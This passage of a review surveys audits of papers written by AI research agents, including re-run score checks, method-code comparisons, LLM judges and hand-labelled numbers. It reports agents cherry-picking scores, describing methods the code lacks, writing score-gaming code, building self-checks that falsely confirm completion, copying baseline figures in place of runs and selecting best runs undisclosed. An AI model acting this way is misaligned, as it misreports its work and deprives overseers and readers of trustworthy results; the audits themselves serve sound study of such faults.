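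But a bad rating does not always mean a mismatch. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 291 also gives a critical rating, because the submission contained data files but no code. FabScore would class most claims in such a submission as unverifiable. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on submission 197 describes code that closely matches the paper, including its formulas and thresholds. But the folder labelled as raw experiment data held only web pages listing file names, so the auditor could not trace any of the reported results and rated the submission medium. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 53 gives a low rating and finds that the code appears to reproduce the reported statistics. Counting the ratings would therefore give a poor estimate of how many papers contain mismatches.

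The auditor also made mistakes. Submission 284 presents BadScientist, a system that generates fake papers to test whether AI reviewers will accept them. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on this submission lists as a critical problem that the code calls GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which it says do not exist. It advises reviewers to ask whether the names are typos. All four were real OpenAI models, and Bianchi and colleagues report that GPT-5 was one of the three AI reviewers at the same conference. The audit report is dated 14 October 2025 but describes the available models "as of January 2025". Claude Code probably relied on its training data and did not look the names up.

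The report's other main criticism was correct, because the submission included none of its experimental results and only linked to them on another site. The high risk rating might have been the same without the error, but a reader who trusted the audit could have concluded that the experiments were impossible.

FabScore could make the same kind of mistake, because its agent is instructed to treat a model or dataset that has never existed as evidence of fabrication. The effect on its results can only be small, since the two reasons in the table that concern non-existent, wrong or unavailable models and datasets cover about 66 claims. If all of these were false alarms, the overall contradicted rate would fall from 21.2% to about 20.2%.

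## Seventy-five papers compared with re-run scores, and the causes of the mismatches

FabScore's agent checked thousands of claims but ran code only when it couldn't settle a claim by reading. Meng and colleagues at Google checked far less in each paper but always tried to run the code. They re-ran the submitted program and compared its score with the main score the paper reported for its solution. They also checked whether the program used the method described in the paper.

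Five systems each wrote three papers on each of five tasks, for a total of 75 papers, each from a separate run. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the choice of model can't explain why some did better than others. Meng and colleagues also traced many of the failed checks to a cause.

The tasks come from ADRS, a benchmark of problems in computer systems:

- placing several language models on shared graphics processors (Prism)
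- copying data between clouds cheaply (Cloudcast)
- balancing the load across the parts of a large model (EPLB)
- reordering a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work (LLM-SQL)
- scheduling database transactions

Each task is to write a program, and an official evaluator runs it and returns one score. This makes the reported result much easier to check than the results of a typical machine learning paper, which may compare many methods on several datasets.

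Two of the systems, the second AI Scientist and AutoResearchClaw, appeared in the first section. DeepScientist is a single agent with separate instructions for coding and writing, while AI-Researcher divides surveying, coding and writing among several agents. The fifth is the auditors' own ScientistOne, which links claims to evidence as it writes. Meng and colleagues had to retry 16 of the 75 runs at least once after a technical failure, but they never repeated a run to get a better score.

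### How the two checks work

For the score check, a language model finds the main score in the paper. The official evaluator then runs the submitted program five times, because some scores vary from run to run. The paper passes if the relative difference between its score and the re-run average is no more than

max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|)

where s̄ is the average of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the program gets the same score every time, σ is zero and the tolerance is 1%. If the five scores average 200 with a standard deviation of 1, the tolerance is 1.5%, so a reported score between 197 and 203 passes. People reviewed every failure before it entered the results.

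The score check excludes EPLB because its score depends partly on how fast the program runs, so the same code would score differently on another machine. That leaves 12 papers per system.

For the method check, LLM judges compare each paper's method section with the code several times, and the majority verdict is used. People reviewed only a sample of these verdicts.

| System | Score confirmed by re-run | Method matches code |
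|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 (92%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 (75%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 (100%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |

Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the other four systems on the method check, because its submitted files contain tuning loops and tracking code as well as the solution. The judges counted this extra code as a departure from the paper. Among those four, 11 of 48 scores failed the re-run and 26 of 60 methods did not match the code.

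A system can do well on one check and badly on the other. Re-running confirmed all but one of DeepScientist's scores, yet two-thirds of its papers described a method that the code did not implement.

### Scores that belonged to something else

AI Scientist-v2 failed the score check seven times. In four of these cases, the paper reported a score that belonged to different code. The system's writing model receives summaries from all four stages of the search, but according to Meng and colleagues, the solution comes from the first two. One Prism paper reports a score of 25.39, but the selected solution scores 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation that changed how the program sets up its first solution.

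Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, saying that the model selected the most favourable score. The gap was 56% in a Cloudcast paper and 17% in one on transaction scheduling. But in the fourth case, another Prism paper, the reported score was 4.7% lower than the solution's actual score. Cherry-picking would not explain that error, which could have happened if the model couldn't tell which score belonged to the final solution.

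The auditors' changes make these cases harder to interpret. AI Scientist-v2 normally uses a language model to choose the best solution, based on the score and other factors such as plot quality. Meng and colleagues added a step that takes the highest score from all four stages. In all 15 runs, this step chose a different algorithm from the one the writing stage had used, and they did not regenerate the papers. They still consider the score check valid for this system. However, the added step should have selected 25.39 over 22.79 unless the higher score was not reproduced on re-evaluation, so it is not entirely clear how the final solution was chosen in the Prism example.

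An AutoResearchClaw paper on LLM-SQL contains a larger error. The official score runs from 0 to 1, but the paper reports 1,538,006.69. The system calculated an internal measure, the sum of squared lengths of the reusable text, and presented it as the benchmark score. The paper is otherwise coherent. It defines its own evaluation, compares the new method with a baseline that scored 1,537,927.99, and draws reasonable conclusions from an improvement of about 0.005%.

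*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against invented numbers, but it would not necessarily catch this error. The system keeps a registry of every value that the experiments produced and rejects a draft if its abstract or results contain a number that is not in the registry. The experiment did produce 1,538,006.69, so the number could pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In one of their own tests, eight supposedly different procedures all produced zeros, and the paper passed because the zeros were real logged values.

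DeepScientist's one failure came from reversing the meaning of a score. The goal in Cloudcast is to minimize cost, but the paper called the cost a "utility" and said that higher was better, which made the worst result, a cost of 1,035.1, look like the best.

### Failed re-runs that are not false reports

A failed score check means that the reported score "does not reappear when the code is re-run" (Meng and Pfister, 2026, *Science One Framework*). This can happen for innocent reasons.

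Two of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures came from how the programs were re-run. The programs contained a loop that tried different settings and kept the best. An environment variable, a switch set outside the program, controlled whether the loop ran. The loop ran during the system's own search, but the re-run skipped it and used the default settings. One Prism paper reports 26.26, the score with tuned settings, while the re-run gave 22.34. The variable's name suggests it came from the evaluation code Meng and colleagues had added to the system's starting template. The 26.26 seems to be a real result, and solutions from three other systems reached the same score. The program used the official evaluator to choose its settings, which may have broken the task's rules, but that is separate from misreporting the score.

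AutoResearchClaw's main problem was packaging. The system plans a project with several files before it receives the requirement to submit a single file. Five of its 15 submitted programs relied on helper files that existed only in the original experiment folder. These programs crashed when run on their own, and the evaluator returned a fallback score that did not match the paper. The crashes show that the submissions were incomplete, but not what the programs scored when all their files were present.

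In Cloudcast, AutoResearchClaw used its own copy of the evaluator, which included a patch that the official version lacked, so the same program could get different scores from the two versions. In transaction scheduling, scores varied by 2–3% because the random seed was not fixed.

Meng and colleagues attribute AutoResearchClaw's seven failures to these three causes. Together with the two skipped tuning loops, that would make nine of the audit's 18 failed score checks attributable to packaging, re-evaluation or noise. However, the individual cases fit these causes less neatly. The paper that reported 1,538,006.69 also crashed on re-run, but its score was misleading regardless. Another paper reported 12.74 on Prism although its program scored 26.24, which made the result look worse. A third failed the check even though it disclosed the breakdown, reporting 0.0 and citing "a critical integration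 failure with the benchmark evaluator framework".

AI-Researcher failed three score checks. One paper gave no score, and in the others the reported and re-run scores differed by between 1% and 4%. Gaps this small could be ordinary variation between runs, but their direction suggests that variation isn't the only cause. Meng and colleagues count nine gaps of less than 5% in a longer list that includes EPLB, and the paper's score was better than the re-run's in all nine. If either direction were equally likely, this would happen only about once in 500 times.

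This pattern can arise without anyone changing a number. A system that tries many versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score will often keep one that scored well by luck, and its score will usually fall when it runs again. The paper then reports a real measurement that overstates how well the program usually does. The mean of several new runs would be a fairer figure.

Other audits also need to separate false claims from claims that nobody can check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compares a system called XCIENTIST with three others, using a rate that combines confirmed mismatches and unverifiable claims. XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% and were lower than the other systems' in all nine comparisons. Most of the difference came from XCIENTIST having fewer unverifiable records, so its lower rates are not evidence that the other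 systems made many more false claims.

Packaging problems may be fairly easy to prevent. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a later system from the same Google group. Its coding agent must supply self-contained scripts and instructions for running them. Without any later repair step, all 50 of its papers passed the score check but only 39 passed the method check, so a program that runs reliably can still be described inaccurately. The later system also used different models and tasks, so the packaging requirement may not be the only reason all 50 passed the score check.

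### Methods that the code does not contain

Excluding AI Scientist-v2, the judges recorded 95 discrepancies between method and code in 25 papers. In 49 of them, something described in the paper was missing, incomplete or replaced by a much simpler fallback. In another 37, the code used a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. Meng and colleagues classify the remaining nine as deceptive code.

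Only 15 of the 25 papers contained a fundamentally different algorithm. The other ten failed because of missing parts or supposedly deceptive code. The judges therefore seem to have applied a stricter standard than the audit's stated rule, which treats omitted implementation details as acceptable simplification. But some of the missing parts were central to the method, so the judges may have been right to fail the ten papers.

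AutoResearchClaw accounts for 47 of the 95 discrepancies. This is unsurprising because its writing model has to describe the method without access to the program's logic. One of its papers, on transaction scheduling, describes a method called STAR that uses a compact binary code to detect conflicts, quickly estimates each schedule's cost, and evenly spaces the transactions most likely to conflict. The program instead detects conflicts with ordinary Python sets, runs the full simulator every time, and places transactions that read the same data next to each other.

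STAR's reported score of 3,311 was about 3% above the re-run average of 3,214, just outside the tolerance. Even if the score had been within the tolerance, a reader who rebuilt STAR from the paper would have built a different program.

Another AutoResearchClaw paper presents a version "without symbiosis" as its final method, but the submitted code runs the rejected version, with symbiosis. The system had evidently tested both and then attached the wrong description to the code.

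All nine discrepancies labelled deceptive come from AutoResearchClaw. In four, an environment variable selects one of several solvers, although the paper describes a single algorithm. Programmers often use such switches to run ablations from one file, so they are weak evidence of deception. The other five are more suspicious, because the code was written to raise the score without solving the task. In one LLM-SQL paper, for example, the program returned an empty list of column changes while rearranging the values internally.

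DeepScientist had 31 discrepancies. Its papers often described a learning process that the program did not contain. One EPLB paper claims an evolutionary search over 27 generations, driven by a language model, but the submitted program is a fixed procedure for balancing load. Meng and colleagues don't trace the cause. One guess is that the writer confused the way the system found the solution with the solution itself, since DeepScientist uses a language model to develop programs.

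AI-Researcher had 12 discrepancies. One Prism paper names iterated local search as its method, but the code uses simulated annealing, a different search method. A Cloudcast paper describes penalties on network links, meant to spread data over different paths. The code contains the penalties but sends all the data along the same path. This looks like a bug, much like the first AI Scientist's supposedly enlarged input.

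### Which explanation fits each cause

The table sorts the main cases by the four explanations from the first section, with a fifth category for failures that arose only in the re-run. Meng and colleagues do not use these categories, so the classification is an interpretation of the causes they report.

| What happened | System | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score taken from an ablation | AI Scientist-v2 | Hand-off fault |
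| Method described without access to its logic | AutoResearchClaw | Hand-off fault, followed by invented text |
| Internal measure presented as the official score | AutoResearchClaw | Probably a hand-off fault |
| Cost presented as a utility | DeepScientist | Invented text |
| Link penalties that have no effect | AI-Researcher | Probably a bug in the code |
| Simple fallback in place of a described mechanism | Several systems | Possibly substitution |
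| Missing helper files, different evaluator or skipped tuning | AutoResearchClaw and AI Scientist-v2 | Packaging or re-evaluation |

The reversed metric is the strongest evidence that the writing model invents content. DeepScientist's writing instructions included the task specification, so the model probably had the right information and still reversed the meaning of the score. In AutoResearchClaw, the writing model did not receive the information it needed and filled the gap with an invented method. The false description of STAR required both the missing hand-off and the invention.

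Substitution is harder to identify. A crude fallback may mean that a system tried to build the described mechanism, failed and used something easier, but it could equally be an early version that nobody replaced. Meng and colleagues analyse the submitted code and papers but do not report the systems' step-by-step reasoning about these choices, so their evidence can't show which explanation is right.

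Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the number of matching methods ranged from three of 15 in AutoResearchClaw to 14 of 15 in ScientistOne. The model's general tendency to invent text can't explain that range by itself. The way a system organises its work, including what it shows the writer and what it checks afterwards, must matter too.

### How fair the comparison is

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the best-scoring system, and designed the audit around the same idea of traceable evidence. ScientistOne checks its own drafts for several of the faults that the audit counts, which gave it an advantage on these measures. The score check leaves little room for favouritism because it compares two numbers by a fixed rule, but the method check depends more on judgement.

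None of the other four systems was designed for ADRS, and AI Scientist-v2 needed especially heavy changes. It was designed on the assumption that research means training machine learning models, and most of its first runs trained neural networks instead of solving the task. Meng and colleagues rewrote its goals for every stage, changed its prompts in 14 places, and created or modified 16 source files. They describe the comparison as a good-faith adaptation, not a definitive ranking. AI Scientist-v2's developers might have obtained better results, particularly on the kind of task it was built for.

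The LLM judges also sometimes disagreed about the same fault. In a separate check for broken task rules, five judges examined each program. Programs from AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne used the same trick to inflate their LLM-SQL scores. Only AI-Researcher received a violation, because a majority of judges flagged its program, while two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. The method check used the same model as its judge and may be similarly inconsistent. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many faults their checks missed, but they expect the true failure rates to be higher than reported.

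The samples are small as well. ScientistOne leads AI-Researcher on the method check by only two papers out of 15, which could easily be chance. Its lead over AutoResearchClaw is much too large to be chance. But the absolute rates are less certain than the order of the systems. *Scientist One*, an undated abstract on Google's research site, describes another version of the audit, with 60 papers from four systems. In that version, only seven of 15 papers from Google's own system matched their code, and no other system had more than two that did.

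## Frontier agents in 2026: 135 papers graded against their own files

The tasks in the Google audit came with an official score, which made each paper's main claim easy to check. Most research has no such score. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and computational chemistry. The problems came from ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories. Each had proposed studies that would follow up on their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published.

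For each problem, the agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed task description. It had to return a follow-up paper, the code behind it and the execution logs. Agents had a server with eight H200 graphics processors for six problems and a smaller machine for the other nine. They had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the benchmark restarted it with a prompt to assess its own work. This repeated until the agent judged the paper complete, for up to five rounds.

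The same agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper in a directory that held all its files, so the mismatches here can't come from a writing stage that is cut off from the code, as AutoResearchClaw's is. An agent could still lose track of what it had done, since some runs took thousands of steps.

### Rules announced in advance

The task description included the rules of conduct the agent would be judged by. For example, every number in the paper had to trace to a log entry. In a task about simulating plasma waves on a quantum computer, the agent had to commit to one model in a dated plan before its validation runs, record any model it abandoned, and report every setting it had planned to test. It could change the fixed parts of the setup if it disclosed the change, but changing them without disclosure while claiming to have complied counted as misrepresentation.

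OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, also one of the nine agents, judged each paper and its files four times. It assessed integrity, completeness and scientific success separately. A paper passed a criterion only if it did so in at least three of the four gradings, so a tie counted as a failure.

Under strict grading, a paper passes the integrity check only if it meets every integrity criterion. A looser grading requires 90% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the judgments, counted 2,376 integrity criteria across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper, so the looser grading usually allows one failure. Under strict grading, an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria would pass the check on only about 40% of its papers.

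No paper met all the conditions for integrity, completeness and scientific success, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check under strict grading. The table's first two numeric columns count the papers that passed, out of 15 per agent, and the last three count the papers with each of the most common faults.

| Agent | Passed, strict | Passed, 90% | Average share of criteria passed | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
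|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
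| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 21 | 31 | | 90 | 85 | 68 |

The choice of threshold matters a lot for the top three agents but not at all for the other six. A typical paper from those six missed six to eight criteria, so it was far from passing.

The three faults in the table correspond roughly to method-code mismatches, unsupported numbers and unperformed work, and many papers had more than one. Less common faults included using held-out test data during development (23 papers) and misreporting a baseline's results (15). Only two papers, one each from Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

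Some papers may have failed without a proven fault. The judge failed about 20% of the integrity criteria, and the average pass rate was about 72%, so nearly a tenth seem to have had no clear verdict. The fault categories account for at most two of GPT-6-Astra's four failed papers. Ties or undecided criteria may explain the other two.

The files or records that the task required were also inadequate in 128 papers. For example, an agent might have left out the dated plan or the training log for each seed. Only one paper, by GPT-6-Astra, passed both the integrity and completeness checks.

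### What the failed criteria were about

Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the integrity criteria by subject and calculated how often the judge marked each kind as failed, because a count of failed papers doesn't show how serious the faults were.

| What the criterion checks | Failed |
|---|---|
| Whether the paper matches the code | 52% |
| Whether numbers trace to recorded output | 38% |
| Whether the paper discloses changes to what should stay fixed | 32% |
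| Whether the agent followed its stated method | 27% |
| Whether claims about what ran are true | 26% |
| Whether the paper treats baselines honestly | 8% |
| Whether the paper reports results selectively | 5% |
| Whether results are hard-coded | 1% |

According to the judge's explanations, the papers describe the work closely but not accurately. One paper reports 400 epochs of training (passes through the training data), but the logs show 320. Another reports an "identical schedule" in every condition, but the records show different ones. A third describes a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applies. A count of failed criteria treats these errors alike, although the missing 80 epochs may have made little difference to the result and a missing term could undermine the paper's whole argument.

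The Google audit's stated rule was to look for a fundamentally different algorithm, so it would probably not have counted the wrong number of epochs. The two audits' mismatch rates therefore aren't comparable. Lee and colleagues report no grades for human-written papers, so it is unclear how many would pass such detailed rules.

The low figure for hard-coded results contrasts with FabScore, where placeholder data made up 40% of the contradicted claims. Newer models may partly explain the difference. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also started with working code and real data, and the rules banned hard-coded results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical fault was a report that no longer matched the work, and their hand labels of individual numbers from 18 of the papers support this.

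Each paper had only about 2.4 criteria on whether numbers could be traced, so the judge looked mainly at headline values. It could easily have missed errors in less prominent results.

### Checks that missed what they were meant to find

Lee and colleagues also read traces of the agents' runs, or trajectories, to study how the agents worked. They chose 64 trajectories at random from an earlier set of 105 runs, which covered seven of the nine agents. The two missing agents, GPT-6-Astra and Claude-Opus-5.5, were among the three that passed any integrity checks. A language model first searched the trajectories for three behaviours the researchers had chosen in advance. Three of the researchers then reviewed all 192 labels, initially agreed on 156 and settled the other 36 by discussion.

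In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent accepted a limited check of its own work as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on with a weaker solution. In 21, it cut required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

The six runs without a weak self-check all came from GPT-5.6-Sol, the only one of these seven agents with any papers that passed the integrity check. This fits the idea that poor checking leaves mismatches uncaught. But GPT-5.6-Sol is a single agent with 12 runs in the sample, and it may differ from the others in many ways.

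In one run, Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four kernel families (types of mathematical function) with a parameter set to 6 and then to 7, but its launch script included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every experiment had finished. The checker took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the original plan, so it reported "41/41" runs complete and no missing outputs.

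The four runs at setting 6 were on neither list, so the checker could not detect that they were missing. Measured against the plan, the result should have been 41 of 45. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews and never ran the four experiments. If the paper described the full plan as completed, it reported experiments that were never run, and the agent had a log that seemed to confirm the claim. An auditor who compared the paper only with that log would also have missed the problem.

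Claude-Opus-4.8 made a similar mistake on a quantum-computing problem. The task required results for four benchmarks on two hardware layouts, A and B. The agent's script listed all eight combinations but checked only for the four B results, and the agent then recorded that both layouts had passed.

The agent skipped two of the A runs because it considered them too expensive and argued that their results would be identical to those of a simpler baseline. It changed its script to copy in the baseline's figures where the runs were missing. It had tested the argument on the other two benchmarks, and it described the shortcut in its log of attempts. The copied figures may well be correct, but this is still a clear case of substitution because the trajectory shows the obstacle, the workaround and the agent's awareness of both.

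Other false statements were almost harmless. In another run, Claude-Opus-4.8 listed its result files, which showed one run of a grid method and ten of each of the others. It then stated that all five methods had ten seeds, and later repeated this in its log. The grid method gives the same answer every time, so nine more runs would have added nothing.

Claude-Opus-4.8 also relied on searches for surface errors. While writing a chemistry paper, it declared the full text verified, and later searched it for compilation errors and placeholder words and found none. More than 500 steps after the first declaration, it noticed that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features the paper claimed to use. It reported that reading the finished text from start to end had revealed nine substantive errors that its searches could not find.

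Some of the behaviour that Lee and colleagues criticise doesn't produce a mismatch. GPT-5.6-Sol found that its new method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote a paper that reported the shortfalls. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, which may be fair, but the agent did not misreport its results.

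### Longer runs were not the cause

A long run produces more files and gives an agent more chances to confuse them. Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours to produce, and those that failed took 9.2. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether length itself was to blame with a regression:

share of criteria passed = constant + β × log(hours) + agent effect + task effect

The agent and task effects account for differences in how well agents perform and how hard the problems are. Without them, β is −5.21, which means that papers from runs twice as long passed about 3.6 percentage points fewer criteria. Including them shrinks β to −0.61, or about 0.4 points fewer per doubling, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.59).

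The original association between run length and integrity arose because some weak agents were also slow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median run took 19.5 hours, while GPT-6-Astra's took 1.3 hours. Lee and colleagues also found no meaningful link between the two when they compared runs by the same agent.

An "agent" here is a model and the software that runs it, and the software differed between companies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the benchmark's test of whether a paper was finished often did not run properly, and this affected some Claude agents far more than others. Some differences between agents may therefore come from the software.

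### A second judge passed twice as many papers

GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results, so it might have favoured its own papers. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists who had set the problems, and the verdicts matched every time on whether a paper had achieved its scientific goal. This is only weak evidence that the integrity verdicts are reliable, because those also depend on the code and logs.

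Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude-Opus-5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed six. It passed seven papers that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by open-weight models, with Anthropic's agents in between. GPT-6-Astra's possible bias is therefore unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's lead, although the sample included only eight papers by OpenAI's agents.

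The judges differed less on individual criteria than on pass counts. The second judge failed a smaller share of the criteria per paper, by 5.4 percentage points, or about one criterion out of 18. Under strict grading, one criterion can decide whether a paper passes, so this small difference doubled the number of passes.

The benchmark's 84% failure rate therefore depends heavily on the judge. The official judge passed 20% of the sample, close to its 16% for all 135 papers. The second judge passed about 40% of the sample. If it did the same on the full set, the failure rate would be around 60%. This is a rough estimate from 30 papers, but most papers had at least one integrity fault by either judge's standard.

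Nobody resolved the judges' disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The second judge also ran in different software with different restrictions on file access, and it graded most of the papers only once. In a test by Lee and colleagues, Claude-Opus-5.5 gave the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 69% of papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6-Astra. Claude-Opus-5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could reflect bias towards its own company's models, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

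### Agents that knew they were selecting results

The judges worked mainly from files, which rarely show whether an agent knew that its report was misleading. InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a new machine learning technique on their own, provides some evidence on this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that they cannot. According to a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026), the agents had to match the gains from SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

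The agents' methods looked better in their reports than they were, because the reports presented the best of many near-identical runs with little or no disclosure. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

Selecting the best of several runs can create an apparent improvement. Suppose ten runs of the same method differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above their average. An agent that selects the best run for every dataset gains this advantage on all of them without improving the method.

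The transcripts show that the agents knew about the selection, so lost results or invented numbers don't explain the misleading reports. This is weaker evidence that the agents meant to deceive, because keeping the best run is a normal part of searching for a solution, and an agent may not recognise that the same practice is misleading when it reports the result.

Selective reporting may also be more common in *Into the Unknown* than the judge's figure of 5%, because each selected number comes from a real run and a judge can detect the problem only by noticing the runs that the paper leaves out. However, the rules there required a plan in advance and a record of abandoned attempts, which may have discouraged selective reporting.

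## Whether an unsupported number was invented or taken from the wrong result

When a judge finds that a paper's numbers contradict its files, the origin of those numbers is still unclear. The agent may have invented them or put real results in the wrong sentence. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand from papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. They also built a program that tries to trace each number to its source.

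### How two people labelled the numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 18 papers, one of which contained no suitable numbers. They considered only numbers that had at least two significant digits and included a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. This rule excludes most whole numbers, so the sample can't show how often papers misreport counts of seeds or training epochs.

For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files. The annotator chose one of four labels. "Traceable" means that a result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes. "Wrong source" means that the value comes from a different result, and "not found" means that it is absent from the files. "Not a claim" covers settings and numbers that the software extracted by mistake.

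One annotator labelled 184 numbers from the first ten papers, refining the rules along the way. The team then froze the rules and drew a held-out sample of 72 numbers from eight new papers. The first annotator labelled all 72, and a co-author who had not worked on the first round independently labelled 48 of them. Neither annotator saw the program's verdicts.

The two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 labels, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the first annotator had revised four labels after an AI-assisted review found that they broke the written rules. With the original labels, kappa was 0.75. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases, so the changes were probably right.

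The first annotator also relabelled 20 numbers from the first round without seeing the earlier labels, and chose the same label for only 15. All five changes were towards "wrong source", which suggests that the first round missed some unsupported numbers. Both annotators were on the research team, and outside annotators would have made the results more convincing.

### Most unsupported numbers matched something in the files

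| Sample | Numbers labelled | Traceable | Wrong-source | Absent | Not a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 184 | 112 | 35 | 4 | 33 |
| Held-out | 72 | 46 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Both | 256 | 158 | 47 | 6 | 45 |

Of the 211 numbers that were real claims, 53 were unsupported. The annotators labelled 47 of these (89%) as wrong-source and six as absent. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the tracing program had certified, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues weighted each number by how many numbers in its paper it represented. This lowered the wrong-source share to 81%. The other 19% is based on only six numbers, so the split is a rough estimate.

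The wrong-source numbers followed a few recurring patterns:

| What went wrong | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The same fidelity, but for the baseline |
| Wrong averaging | A mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's error, or the absolute error |
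| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a model given raw input | An error of 0.1437 for a model with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | An overhead factor of 1.57 | A running time of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in the training configuration |

The first four rows look like real results reported in the wrong place. The last two are less convincing. An agent is unlikely to have taken an overhead factor from a timer. It more likely calculated or invented 1.57, which then matched the timer value by coincidence.

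A wrong number often matches a value in an agent's files by chance, because there are only about a thousand three-decimal values between 0 and 1, and the files can contain many thousands of numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by adding seven units in the last decimal place to 1,351 reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

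An invented number would therefore usually match some result by chance, and an annotator might label it wrong-source. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would be expected to match a result, the same as the number labelled wrong-source. So the count alone can't show that misattribution is more common than invention.

The kind of match is better evidence than the mere existence of one. When a paper reports a baseline's fidelity as the proposed method's, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence than when a number matches a timer. Only 19% of the deliberately wrong values matched an entry whose wording also fitted the sentence reasonably well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe matches with unrelated lines as "a few cases" but do not give a count for each pattern. Misattribution is probably more common than invention in these papers, but 81% may well overstate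 its share.

The labels also miss placeholder data, because made-up values in a result file count as traceable if the paper reports them correctly. This may matter little in a benchmark where the judge found few hard-coded results, but it would matter more for the papers in FabScore's audit. The split between wrong-source and absent numbers could also be quite different for other systems.

Other audits do not make this distinction. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 papers written by three coding agents, along with the papers' files. Its category "fabricated results" includes any reported number that does not match the experiment's output, as well as mismatches between method and code. It found such problems in 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, 31% of those by Claude Code and 5% of those by Codex. It reports that Kimi Code sometimes invented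 results outright, but gives no separate rate for this. Some of the numbers it calls fabricated would probably count as wrong-source under Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rules.

### Why an absent number may not be invented

A correct number can be missing from every result file. Suppose the files record errors of 0.40 for a baseline and 0.31 for a new method, and the paper reports a 22.5% reduction. The percentage is right, but the agent may have calculated it while writing the paper and never saved it.

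Some of the six absent numbers seem to have arisen this way. Others were quoted from earlier literature, and some had no candidate source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone do not justify calling any of the six fabricated.

Recalculating a number can settle some of these cases. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from published machine learning papers. A language model auditor traced each number to the run that produced it. If the logs did not settle a claim, the auditor wrote scripts to recalculate the result from the saved output. A similar check would confirm the 22.5% reduction, but it would not help if the agent had deleted the underlying output.

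### How the tracing program works

The obvious automatic check, searching the result files for the reported number, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, and rejected only three of the 211 labelled claims.

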